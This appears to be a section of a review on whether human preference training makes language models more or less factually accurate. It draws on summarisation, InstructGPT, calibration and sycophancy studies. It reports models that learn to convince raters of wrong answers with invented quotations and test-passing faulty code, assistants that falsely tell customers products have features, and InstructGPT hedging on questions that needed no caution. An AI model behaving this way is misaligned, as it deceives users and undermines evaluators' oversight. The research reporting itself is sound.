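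Collecting new human comparisons during training may matter more for facts than for style. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser on comparisons of the starting model's samples, and another on comparisons collected as the policy changed. Raters preferred the second 71% of the time, and the first often wrote inaccurate summaries. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, the two methods worked about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this is because style takes very little data to learn.

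### Errors that raters notice, miss or like

The calculation for the wrong year depends on nearly every rater noticing the error. Suppose instead that 20% of raters know when the bridge opened and the rest choose at random. The true date then wins 20% of the comparisons plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% in total. The reward gap is only 0.405, and the wrong year still has a probability of 0.22.

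However, the raters who miss the error may not choose at random. If the wrong version sounds more confident and they favour it 70% of the time, the true date wins only 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 44% of comparisons. The gap is now −0.241, and training raises the probability of the wrong year from 0.30 to 0.35. In this case, at least 29% of raters would have to notice the error before training made the wrong year less likely.

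The size of these effects depends on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, both of which allow much larger changes than $\beta = 1$. The alternative word starts with a probability of 0.30, and the last three columns give its probability after training.

| Alternative to the reference | Raters who prefer the reference | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
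|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 55% | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Wrong year, almost all notice | 95% | 3 | 0.02 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Wrong year, 20% notice, others choose at random | 60% | 0.405 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Wrong year, 20% notice, others lean towards it | 44% | −0.241 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

At $\beta = 1$, training treats the wrong year that few people notice almost the same as the synonym. Lowering $\beta$ more strongly suppresses every error that a majority votes against, however slim the majority, but it also makes the model regularly produce false statements that people only slightly prefer. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses economics to reach the same conclusion, that the reweighting improves output when the learned reward tracks true quality and can amplify the reward's mistakes when it doesn't.

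Rafailov and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it half the time, as a model trained to imitate human text might. Preference training does not automatically solve this. If half the raters share the misconception and choose accordingly, the true and false answers each win 50% of comparisons, so the reward gap between them is zero and the policy keeps asserting the falsehood as often as before.

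Best-of-$n$ sampling, which takes less compute than training the policy against a reward model, ignores the size of the gap between scores. The policy writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy gives the wrong year 30% of the time and the reward model scores the correct year higher, the developer keeps the wrong year only when all the samples contain it. With four samples, this happens 0.8% of the time, whether 95% or 60% of raters preferred the correct year. But if the reward model scores the wrong year even slightly higher, the developer keeps it whenever at least one of the four samples contains it, which happens 76% of the time.

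Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when optimisation makes any given fault more common in the responses to a prompt. The optimal policy shows the fault more often than the starting policy exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses with the fault than among those without it. Comparing average rewards is not always enough, because a few faulty responses with very high rewards can dominate the average of the exponential. The change is also proportional to the product of the two groups' starting shares, so a model that already gets a fact right almost every time will hardly change.

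One study examined sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges the model's answer. For each question, the study compared 64 generated responses that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the user, scoring them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

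### Consistency is a poor measure of severity

The severity of an error can arguably be inferred from raters' choices. When raters' judgements are noisy, they are less likely to miss a large difference in quality than a small one, so more of them will choose the same way. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, under mild conditions, the learned reward ranks responses by their average value to raters if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response.

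Factual errors break that assumption, because the chance of noticing one depends on the fact. Almost anyone can spot a spelling mistake, but only a pharmacist may notice a wrong drug dose. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's knowledge. They show that the learned reward then ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value from choices alone, even with unlimited comparisons.

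Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by one point each and the other 20% better off by 50 points each. On average, users gain 9.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without the mention, so training removes it. They also warn that weighting preferences by their strength would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

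The problem would remain even if all raters had the same knowledge and tastes. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap. To prove that choices are insufficient, they use two models, one better on a medical prompt and the other better on a spelling prompt. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm using those data must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

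Training can lower the total loss while raising the loss on some comparisons. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, the total loss fell, but 27% of the individual losses ended higher than they began.

Liu and colleagues describe one possible repair, which gives each rater a reliability $k$ and models their choices as $\sigma(k \, \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. In the bridge example, this could give more weight to the 20% who know the date. Liu and colleagues add that a single number per rater may be too crude, because a person can be reliable on some prompts but not others.

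Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response, then rank responses by the low end of that range, which penalises responses that divide raters. They tested this method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher on 25% of these prompts. The best version of their method did so on 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two percentage points lower. Errors that only some raters catch should also produce a wide range, but so should harmless differences in taste.

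As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters what they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Raters reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than choosing between the responses. One rater valued replacing an error code with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34, while another valued a more formal definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum then changed the DPO loss so that the implied reward gap had to match the stated amount.

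The new model picked the preferred response about as often as ordinary DPO, 51.6% against 51.1%, but it was right about different pairs. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 47.2% on pairs that another AI model judged to differ in substance, and fell from 66.7% to 55.6% on pairs that differed in style. Asking raters for amounts shifted training towards improvements they considered important. It can't help with errors they miss, because a rater who doesn't know that 1923 is wrong would pay nothing to have it corrected.

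## Training experiments on summarisation

Raters can only penalise errors they notice. In summarisation, they can check each summary against its source, so preference training should correct factual errors in this task if it can correct them in any.

### Style from 5,000 choices

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the style tasks, the model read a few lines from a novel and continued them for about 24 tokens. Raters picked the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

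Raters preferred a model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and a model trained on 20,000 choices did no better. They also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained using an automatic classifier of positive product reviews, so the human choices contained information about cheerfulness in fiction that the classifier lacked.

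In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. In all three of the cheerful model's continuations printed in the paper, a policeman smiles. The model made the text happier by changing what happens in it. That is harmless in a novel, but a news summariser that did the same would invent facts.

### Summarisers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and another 60,000 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Reddit posts included a short summary by their author, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and the news articles came with bullet-point highlights. Raters preferred the trained model to a supervised one on 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles. They also preferred it to the human-written summaries, on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, which the researchers found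 worrying.

The fine-tuned model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It was selective about where it copied from, reproducing the first three words of 28% of all Reddit posts but only 0.2% of those that opened with a greeting such as "hi". However, the pretrained model also skipped greetings, so the reward model may have taught the fine-tuned model only to copy.

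The researchers then read 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted a summary as accurate only if the source supported everything in it.

| Training | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then preferences | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

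The model in the last row made far fewer factual errors because it copied whole sentences from the article instead of paraphrasing, and copied sentences usually stay true. The model in the third row, which started from the supervised model, kept paraphrasing and copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Its accuracy barely changed, and with 30 summaries per cell the small gains could be chance. The models that paraphrased still swapped names and merged sentences that did not belong together.

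Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. Raters had instructions to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but none against copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied, and it was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. This fits the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the pretrained model's probability for each response. Accurate paraphrases would also have satisfied the instructions, but the pretrained model rarely wrote them.

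That does not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Raters chose the first three sentences of the source over the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The second explanation is that some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since recognising a copied sentence takes much less time than verifying a paraphrase. The researchers missed this in quality control because they needed the raters' choices quickly, while the policy was still training. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the raters only about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

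### Closer work with the raters

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, tried again. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. New raters practised on shared examples, where they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and could ask questions in a chat room. The team dismissed the weakest performers. Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

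In a test on pairs of summaries from one supervised model, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing between two options gives 50% agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, agreement between raters and researchers rose from around 0.2 in 2019 to 0.54. But when both summaries came from the same preference-trained model, even the researchers agreed only about 65% of the time, so each round of training leaves differences that are harder to judge.

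The new ratings also help in assessing the old ones. On news, the new raters too preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written highlights, rating them 6.23 against 5.54 out of 7. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of these judgements and found 20 in which the rater strongly favoured the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. The news raters of 2019 may therefore have had good reasons for their choices. On Reddit posts, however, the new raters scored copied sentences poorly. The two studies selected their posts differently, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that the earlier Reddit raters were taking a shortcut.

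### Coverage gained more than accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The rate for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70%. However, further training against an earlier reward model eventually made summaries worse.

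Length explained some of this preference. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit of 48 tokens. To estimate the result for summaries of equal length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from each summary's source and length. With this adjustment, the 70% preference rate fell to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

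Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Summaries from the larger preference-trained model scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The model scored higher than its supervised counterpart on all four scales, but it improved most on coverage, where the faults are omissions rather than factual or stylistic errors. Coherence had little room to improve because every model scored highly on it, as one would expect if imitation is enough to teach fluent writing.

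The instructions help to explain this, because they listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of weight, with the essence of the post first, clarity second, accuracy third and style last. Stiennon and colleagues print a case in which these qualities conflicted. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and about her bridal party. One summary mentions the bridal party but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four of the seven raters chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this example to show the conflict, so it is not evidence of how often such conflicts arise. A reward model fitted to those seven votes would score the inaccurate summary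 slightly higher.

Raters judged the preference-trained models' summaries to be more accurate, and this time copying can't explain the improvement. The larger preference-trained model scored 46% on a measure of how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in the post, slightly below the 49% of its supervised counterpart. The smaller one scored 53%, against 49% for its counterpart. These results are better evidence than those from 2019 that preference training can reduce factual errors in paraphrased text. However, the accuracy ratings came from the same pool of raters who supplied the training comparisons, and OpenAI acknowledged that the models still sometimes wrote inaccurate summaries.

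An independent check found a smaller difference. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, ran the published summaries through an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another. It passed 94.6% of the preference-trained model's Reddit summaries and 94.1% of those from their own supervised model. The two models had different pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. The preference-trained summaries were also about a third longer, which gave them more room for errors, so a similar pass rate implies somewhat fewer errors per word. The classifier is also lenient. On a different set of news summaries by a supervised model, it passed 64%, while human raters found only 27% of a sample fully supported by the article.

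The models trained on Reddit also summarised news without further training. The table gives raters' overall scores for the larger models and some alternatives.

| News summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| Preference-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
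| T5, a larger model supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The preference-trained model nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. What it had learned about summarising carried over from Reddit to news, even though about two thirds of its training posts concerned relationships. Raters also rewarded length, since the ratings in the table rise with summary length from the first row to the last.

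### Comparisons that differ mainly in their facts

If overall judgements trade accuracy against coverage, one remedy is to build pairs of summaries that differ in little except accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) does this without any raters.

1. The model writes two nearly identical summaries of the same text. One way is to take its two most probable candidates from beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial texts going instead of committing to one token at a time.
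2. Two inexpensive automatic metrics score both summaries. One measures how similar the summary is in meaning to the source, and the other estimates whether the source entails the summary.
3. The pair goes into the training set only if both metrics rank the two summaries the same way, which happens for roughly two thirds of pairs.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Neither metric is reliable on its own. When Ye and colleagues trained a small Llama model on news using only the entailment metric, its factual score fell from 86.1 to 84.3 in one of two settings. With both metrics and the filter, it rose to 87.1. The filter did not always improve on combining the metrics alone. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did slightly better without it on Reddit posts.

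The following scores for Reddit summaries come from AlignScore, a third factuality metric that was not used in training. The middle column gives the scores of models trained by RLHF on people's overall preferences.

| Model | Before preference training | Human comparisons | Pairs chosen by two metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
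| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on human comparisons lowered the factual score of all three models. This conflicts with the accuracy ratings that Stiennon and colleagues collected, though neither result is conclusive. Stiennon's raters read the posts and compared models that differed only in training. Ye and colleagues used only automatic judges, and GPT-J's score fell on AlignScore but rose slightly on a second metric, FactCC. The two studies also used different models and training runs, which may explain some of the difference. Still, this result and the near tie in the entailment test make the gain in accuracy look much less certain than the gain in coverage.

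The metric-trained models became more accurate partly by leaving out details they might get wrong. Training on human comparisons had instead encouraged models to include more detail. When Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare summaries for overall quality, including how informative and readable they were, it chose the RLHF summaries over the metric-trained ones about 60% of the time and gave their additional detail as a reason.

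Training improved factual scores much more when the paired summaries were similar. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, BART began with a factual score of 61.9. Training on nearly identical pairs raised it to 86.6, but training on pairs with little wording in common raised it only to 72.0. This is expected when a single judgement covers a whole response, since a factual difference is easily lost among many others. Correct labels also mattered. An earlier method, which always treats the beam-search summary as the better one, left BART's score almost unchanged at 62.0 with the same nearly identical pairs.

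### The same effort spent on demonstrations

The 2020 comparison between preference training and supervised training was unequal because the preference judgements had taken thousands of hours of paid work, while the supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues said that a fair test would spend as many hours on careful demonstrations, which they could not afford. Part of the apparent benefit of preference training might therefore have come from paying people to work carefully.

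Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) carried out much of the missing test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. The same trained raters wrote summaries of short passages from novels and compared summaries written by a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained some models only on demonstrations, and others on demonstrations followed by an equal number of comparisons.

A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons was about as good as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, by which point additional demonstrations were adding little.

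Comparisons also took less time to collect. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including reading the passage, and a comparison about 1.8 minutes, because raters made three for each passage they read. At those rates, the 20,000 demonstrations would take about 2,170 hours and the better-performing mixture about 1,380. The test does not show that comparisons could replace the first few thousand demonstrations, because every preference-trained model in it began with at least 5,000.

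This makes it unlikely that the 2020 result came only from spending more. It does not show how much better the Reddit models would have been with good demonstrations. It also measures the overall quality of summaries, so it does not show whether comparisons are a cheaper way to remove factual errors in particular. Wu and colleagues had raters highlight the inaccurate, incoherent or incomplete parts of some summaries. Training on these highlights before fitting the reward model brought no benefit, though they describe the attempt as very exploratory.

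They also dealt with length more directly than the earlier study had. They asked raters to judge how well each summary used its length, as if summaries of 100 and 200 tokens had been written to different length limits. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on the ratings.

### Books, where raters cannot read the source

The passages in that test were part of a larger project to summarise whole novels. A rater needed more than 12 hours to read a book, which was far too long for collecting thousands of comparisons. Wu and colleagues therefore split each book into passages of about 600 tokens and had the model summarise each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the book. At every level, raters judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, which they could read in a few minutes.

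For the final test, raters read 40 popular books published in 2020 and scored summaries of them. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did clearly better with preference training than with supervised training. Raters gave a little over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, a score they also gave some human-written summaries, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse than people's.

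The most frequent and serious fault raters reported was factual error. The model confused characters, credited them with one another's actions and got their relationships wrong. It sometimes added information from outside the book. For example, its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters who appear only in the original trilogy. It also missed the main point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention that he had been president.

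The training comparisons could not correct some of these errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Raters comparing summaries of that passage had no reason to prefer the correct reading, and raters at the next level up worked from a summary that already said he had proposed. The summarisation experiments show gains where a person can check the summary against the source, but here raters could check it only against a text that no longer contained the evidence.

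## Training experiments on general assistants

Most requests to a general assistant come with no source text. Of the customer prompts Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% were requests for new writing and 12.4% were open questions. Only 4.2% were requests for a summary, and 2.6% were questions about a supplied passage.

### What preference training added to InstructGPT

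InstructGPT was trained from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pretrained model, in three sizes of up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3.

Raters also marked whether a response made something up in closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

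This comparison measures two stages of training together. To isolate the effect of preference training, we need the rate for the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The paper shows that rate as a bar in a chart, and a table in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the number. The table's figures combine the three model sizes.

| | GPT-3 | Supervised only | InstructGPT |
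|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA, a test of open questions | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the made-up content, but preference training then more than doubled the amount that remained. InstructGPT's rate of made-up content is 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper. Neither document explains the difference, but the supervised model's rate was much lower than either figure.

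The instructions to raters may explain part of the increase. During training, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model had learned from judgements that gave facts less weight than the evaluation did. Raters also marked each response as a whole, and a longer reply has more chances to contain something invented. The comparison is imperfect, because the supervised model made 16 passes through the demonstrations, while preference training started from a version that had made only two. Even so, raters could check responses to these tasks against the prompt, and Stiennon's raters had found that accuracy improved under similar conditions.

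Preference training also lowered scores on reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP, where the answer depends on a supplied passage. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this decline by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and the InstructGPT figures above are for models trained this way. Mixing worked better than a stronger KL penalty, which kept the model closer to its starting policy but did not fully preserve its abilities.

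### Open questions and excessive hedging

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In OpenAI's table, preference training nearly doubled the score and supervised fine-tuning did not improve it, which is the reverse of the closed-domain result.

In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues claimed that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the final version they claim only that it did so more often, and they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the improvement. Human ratings showed a small but statistically significant gain over GPT-3, except that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

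Some of the change came from caution. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the preference-trained ones tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood confidently. That is an improvement, but the preference-trained models also gave cautious answers to questions that didn't call for caution. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered the theories of "some experts" and left the decision to the individual.

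Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging arose because they had told raters to reward humility, and the reward model picked this up. They blame the sock answer's other fault, accepting a false premise, on a shortage of training questions with false premises. In both replies, the model expressed doubt without having learned when it was justified. Preference training had added a stylistic error to both, and the sock answer also contained a factual one.

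### Confidence in GPT-4

Besides counting false statements, researchers can check whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) compared the pretrained GPT-4 with the finished model on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 0.007 before the later training to 0.074 after it.

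The model retained its knowledge of the material. On a set of exams, the pretrained version answered 73.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the finished version 74.0%. The report also describes a large improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF. A model can thus give more truthful answers while its probabilities become a less reliable indication of which answers are correct.

RLHF may damage calibration because its optimal policy reweights each answer's probability according to its reward. Unless the reward tracks the chance that an answer is true, probabilities that matched the evidence before training will no longer match it afterwards. OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from this reweighting and how much from supervised fine-tuning.

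### When the supervised stage does the harm

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness at each stage and found a different pattern from InstructGPT's. They used four open models from the Pythia and Llama families, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly during the supervised stage.

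The difference probably comes from what the models imitated. OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations specifically for the model to imitate. Li and colleagues used responses written by a language model, taking the preferred ones from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations. A preferred response is only the better of two, so it may still contain errors for the model to imitate.

Their results on toxic language illustrate this. By an automatic measure, 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred responses made the models slightly more toxic. PPO and DPO, which also learn from the rejected responses, then reduced toxicity, though the changes were small and varied between models. Comparisons could correct false statements in the same way, but only if raters had tended to reject responses that contained them.

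Other work also finds harm in the supervised stage. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters on instructions increased hallucination, because the model borrowed wording from similar training examples. This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between invented and real places. The paper also found that fine-tuning with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters, taught the model little beyond how to begin a response and what style to use. Lin, Gao and colleagues, whose FLAME experiments reward accuracy directly, found that the usual training often produces more false facts, with causes in both stages.

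The 25% figure is weak evidence about larger assistants. With four or five options per question, guessing gets 20 to 25% right, so small models that start near that level have little accuracy to lose. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but did not test any.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how preference training affects raters' own judgement, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after its preference training, on tasks where the researchers knew which answers were right.

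The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose an answer and argued for it. Raters could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers hired 35 raters online, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Raters earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one.

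The researchers tried two reward models on this task. They trained one on earlier judgements of similar arguments, which people had made without a time limit. They trained the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.

The second task was programming. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult problems, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. No large set of human judgements existed for this task, so the reward was a simple imitation of the students' habit of trying a few easy tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and the students' judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the judgements of different students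 and only 0.49 between actual correctness and the students' judgements.

In all three set-ups, raters approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
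| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters who had read the trained model's arguments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers to each reading question.

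Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters on the two reading set-ups and for 90% on programming, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increase. Raters didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

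### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one, the model started by defending answer A and finished by defending answer B. The trained model argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one example, about moving funds to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer. The earlier version gave a general argument about costs. The trained version gave what looked like quotations, with figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and the rater cited these figures as a reason for agreeing.

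Raters can tell without reading the passage that an argument contradicts itself. Training removed the contradictions but left the false conclusions in place. This improved the text by making it more coherent, but it also removed a sign that raters had been using to catch the errors that mattered.

The same happened with programs. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of a student's tests. One of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8% of the full test set for its problem, while the earlier model's attempt passed 58.3% but had an easily found mistake. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so students had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

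Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The control run with a correct reward

Wen and colleagues tested whether the training method was bad at teaching the task and would have produced persuasive but wrong answers with any reward. They trained models with the same method but rewarded actual correctness, which meant choosing the right answer to a reading question or writing a program that passed every test.

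These models gave more correct answers than before, so the training method worked. When they were wrong, they also misled raters far less often than the models trained on the imperfect rewards. This control suggests that the cause was the gap between the reward and the truth. It is also hard to argue that 7-billion-parameter models were too weak to improve, since the same kind of model improved with a better reward.

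The time limit affects how widely the result applies. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. Raters with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the reward model in the table's first row was trained on untimed judgements, and the policy trained with it still produced the largest rise in raters' errors on reading questions. Careful labels therefore did not prevent the problem, at least once a reward model had learned them imperfectly.

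The reward in the programming experiment came from two tests, which stood in for hasty checking. Optimising that reward is not quite the same as optimising a reward model fitted to people's choices, so the result may not hold for models trained that way.

### A shopping assistant that the customer cannot check

Wen's raters could consult the passage, but the user in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has no access to the facts. An assistant helps a customer choose among three products in a simulated shop. The assistant has a table of the products' features, some of which may be missing, and the customer sees only the prices.

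The researchers varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the one feature the customer wanted, listed it as lacking that feature, or left the information out. They ran 3,600 such scenarios, and another language model classified what the assistant told the customer. The next table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

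| What the assistant's table showed | Said the product had the feature, before and after | Left it uncertain, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5%, 97.8% | 8.8%, 1.0% |
| Not stated | 20.9%, 84.5% | 62.3%, 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8%, 67.9% | 26.3%, 6.3% |

The odds that the assistant claimed the feature rose by a factor of about 21 when the table left it out and 16 when the product lacked it. More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating. Customers who hear good news have no reason to give the reply a lower rating until the product arrives.

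Did the model lose track of the facts, or did it stop reporting them? Liang and colleagues compared each claim with the probability $p$ that the model gave to the same statement in a multiple-choice question. They define an index of indifference to truth as

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the reply asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its multiple-choice answers exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. After RLHF it rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the main change was in what the model asserted, and that its estimates of the truth changed less. If so, teaching the model more facts would not have fixed the problem.

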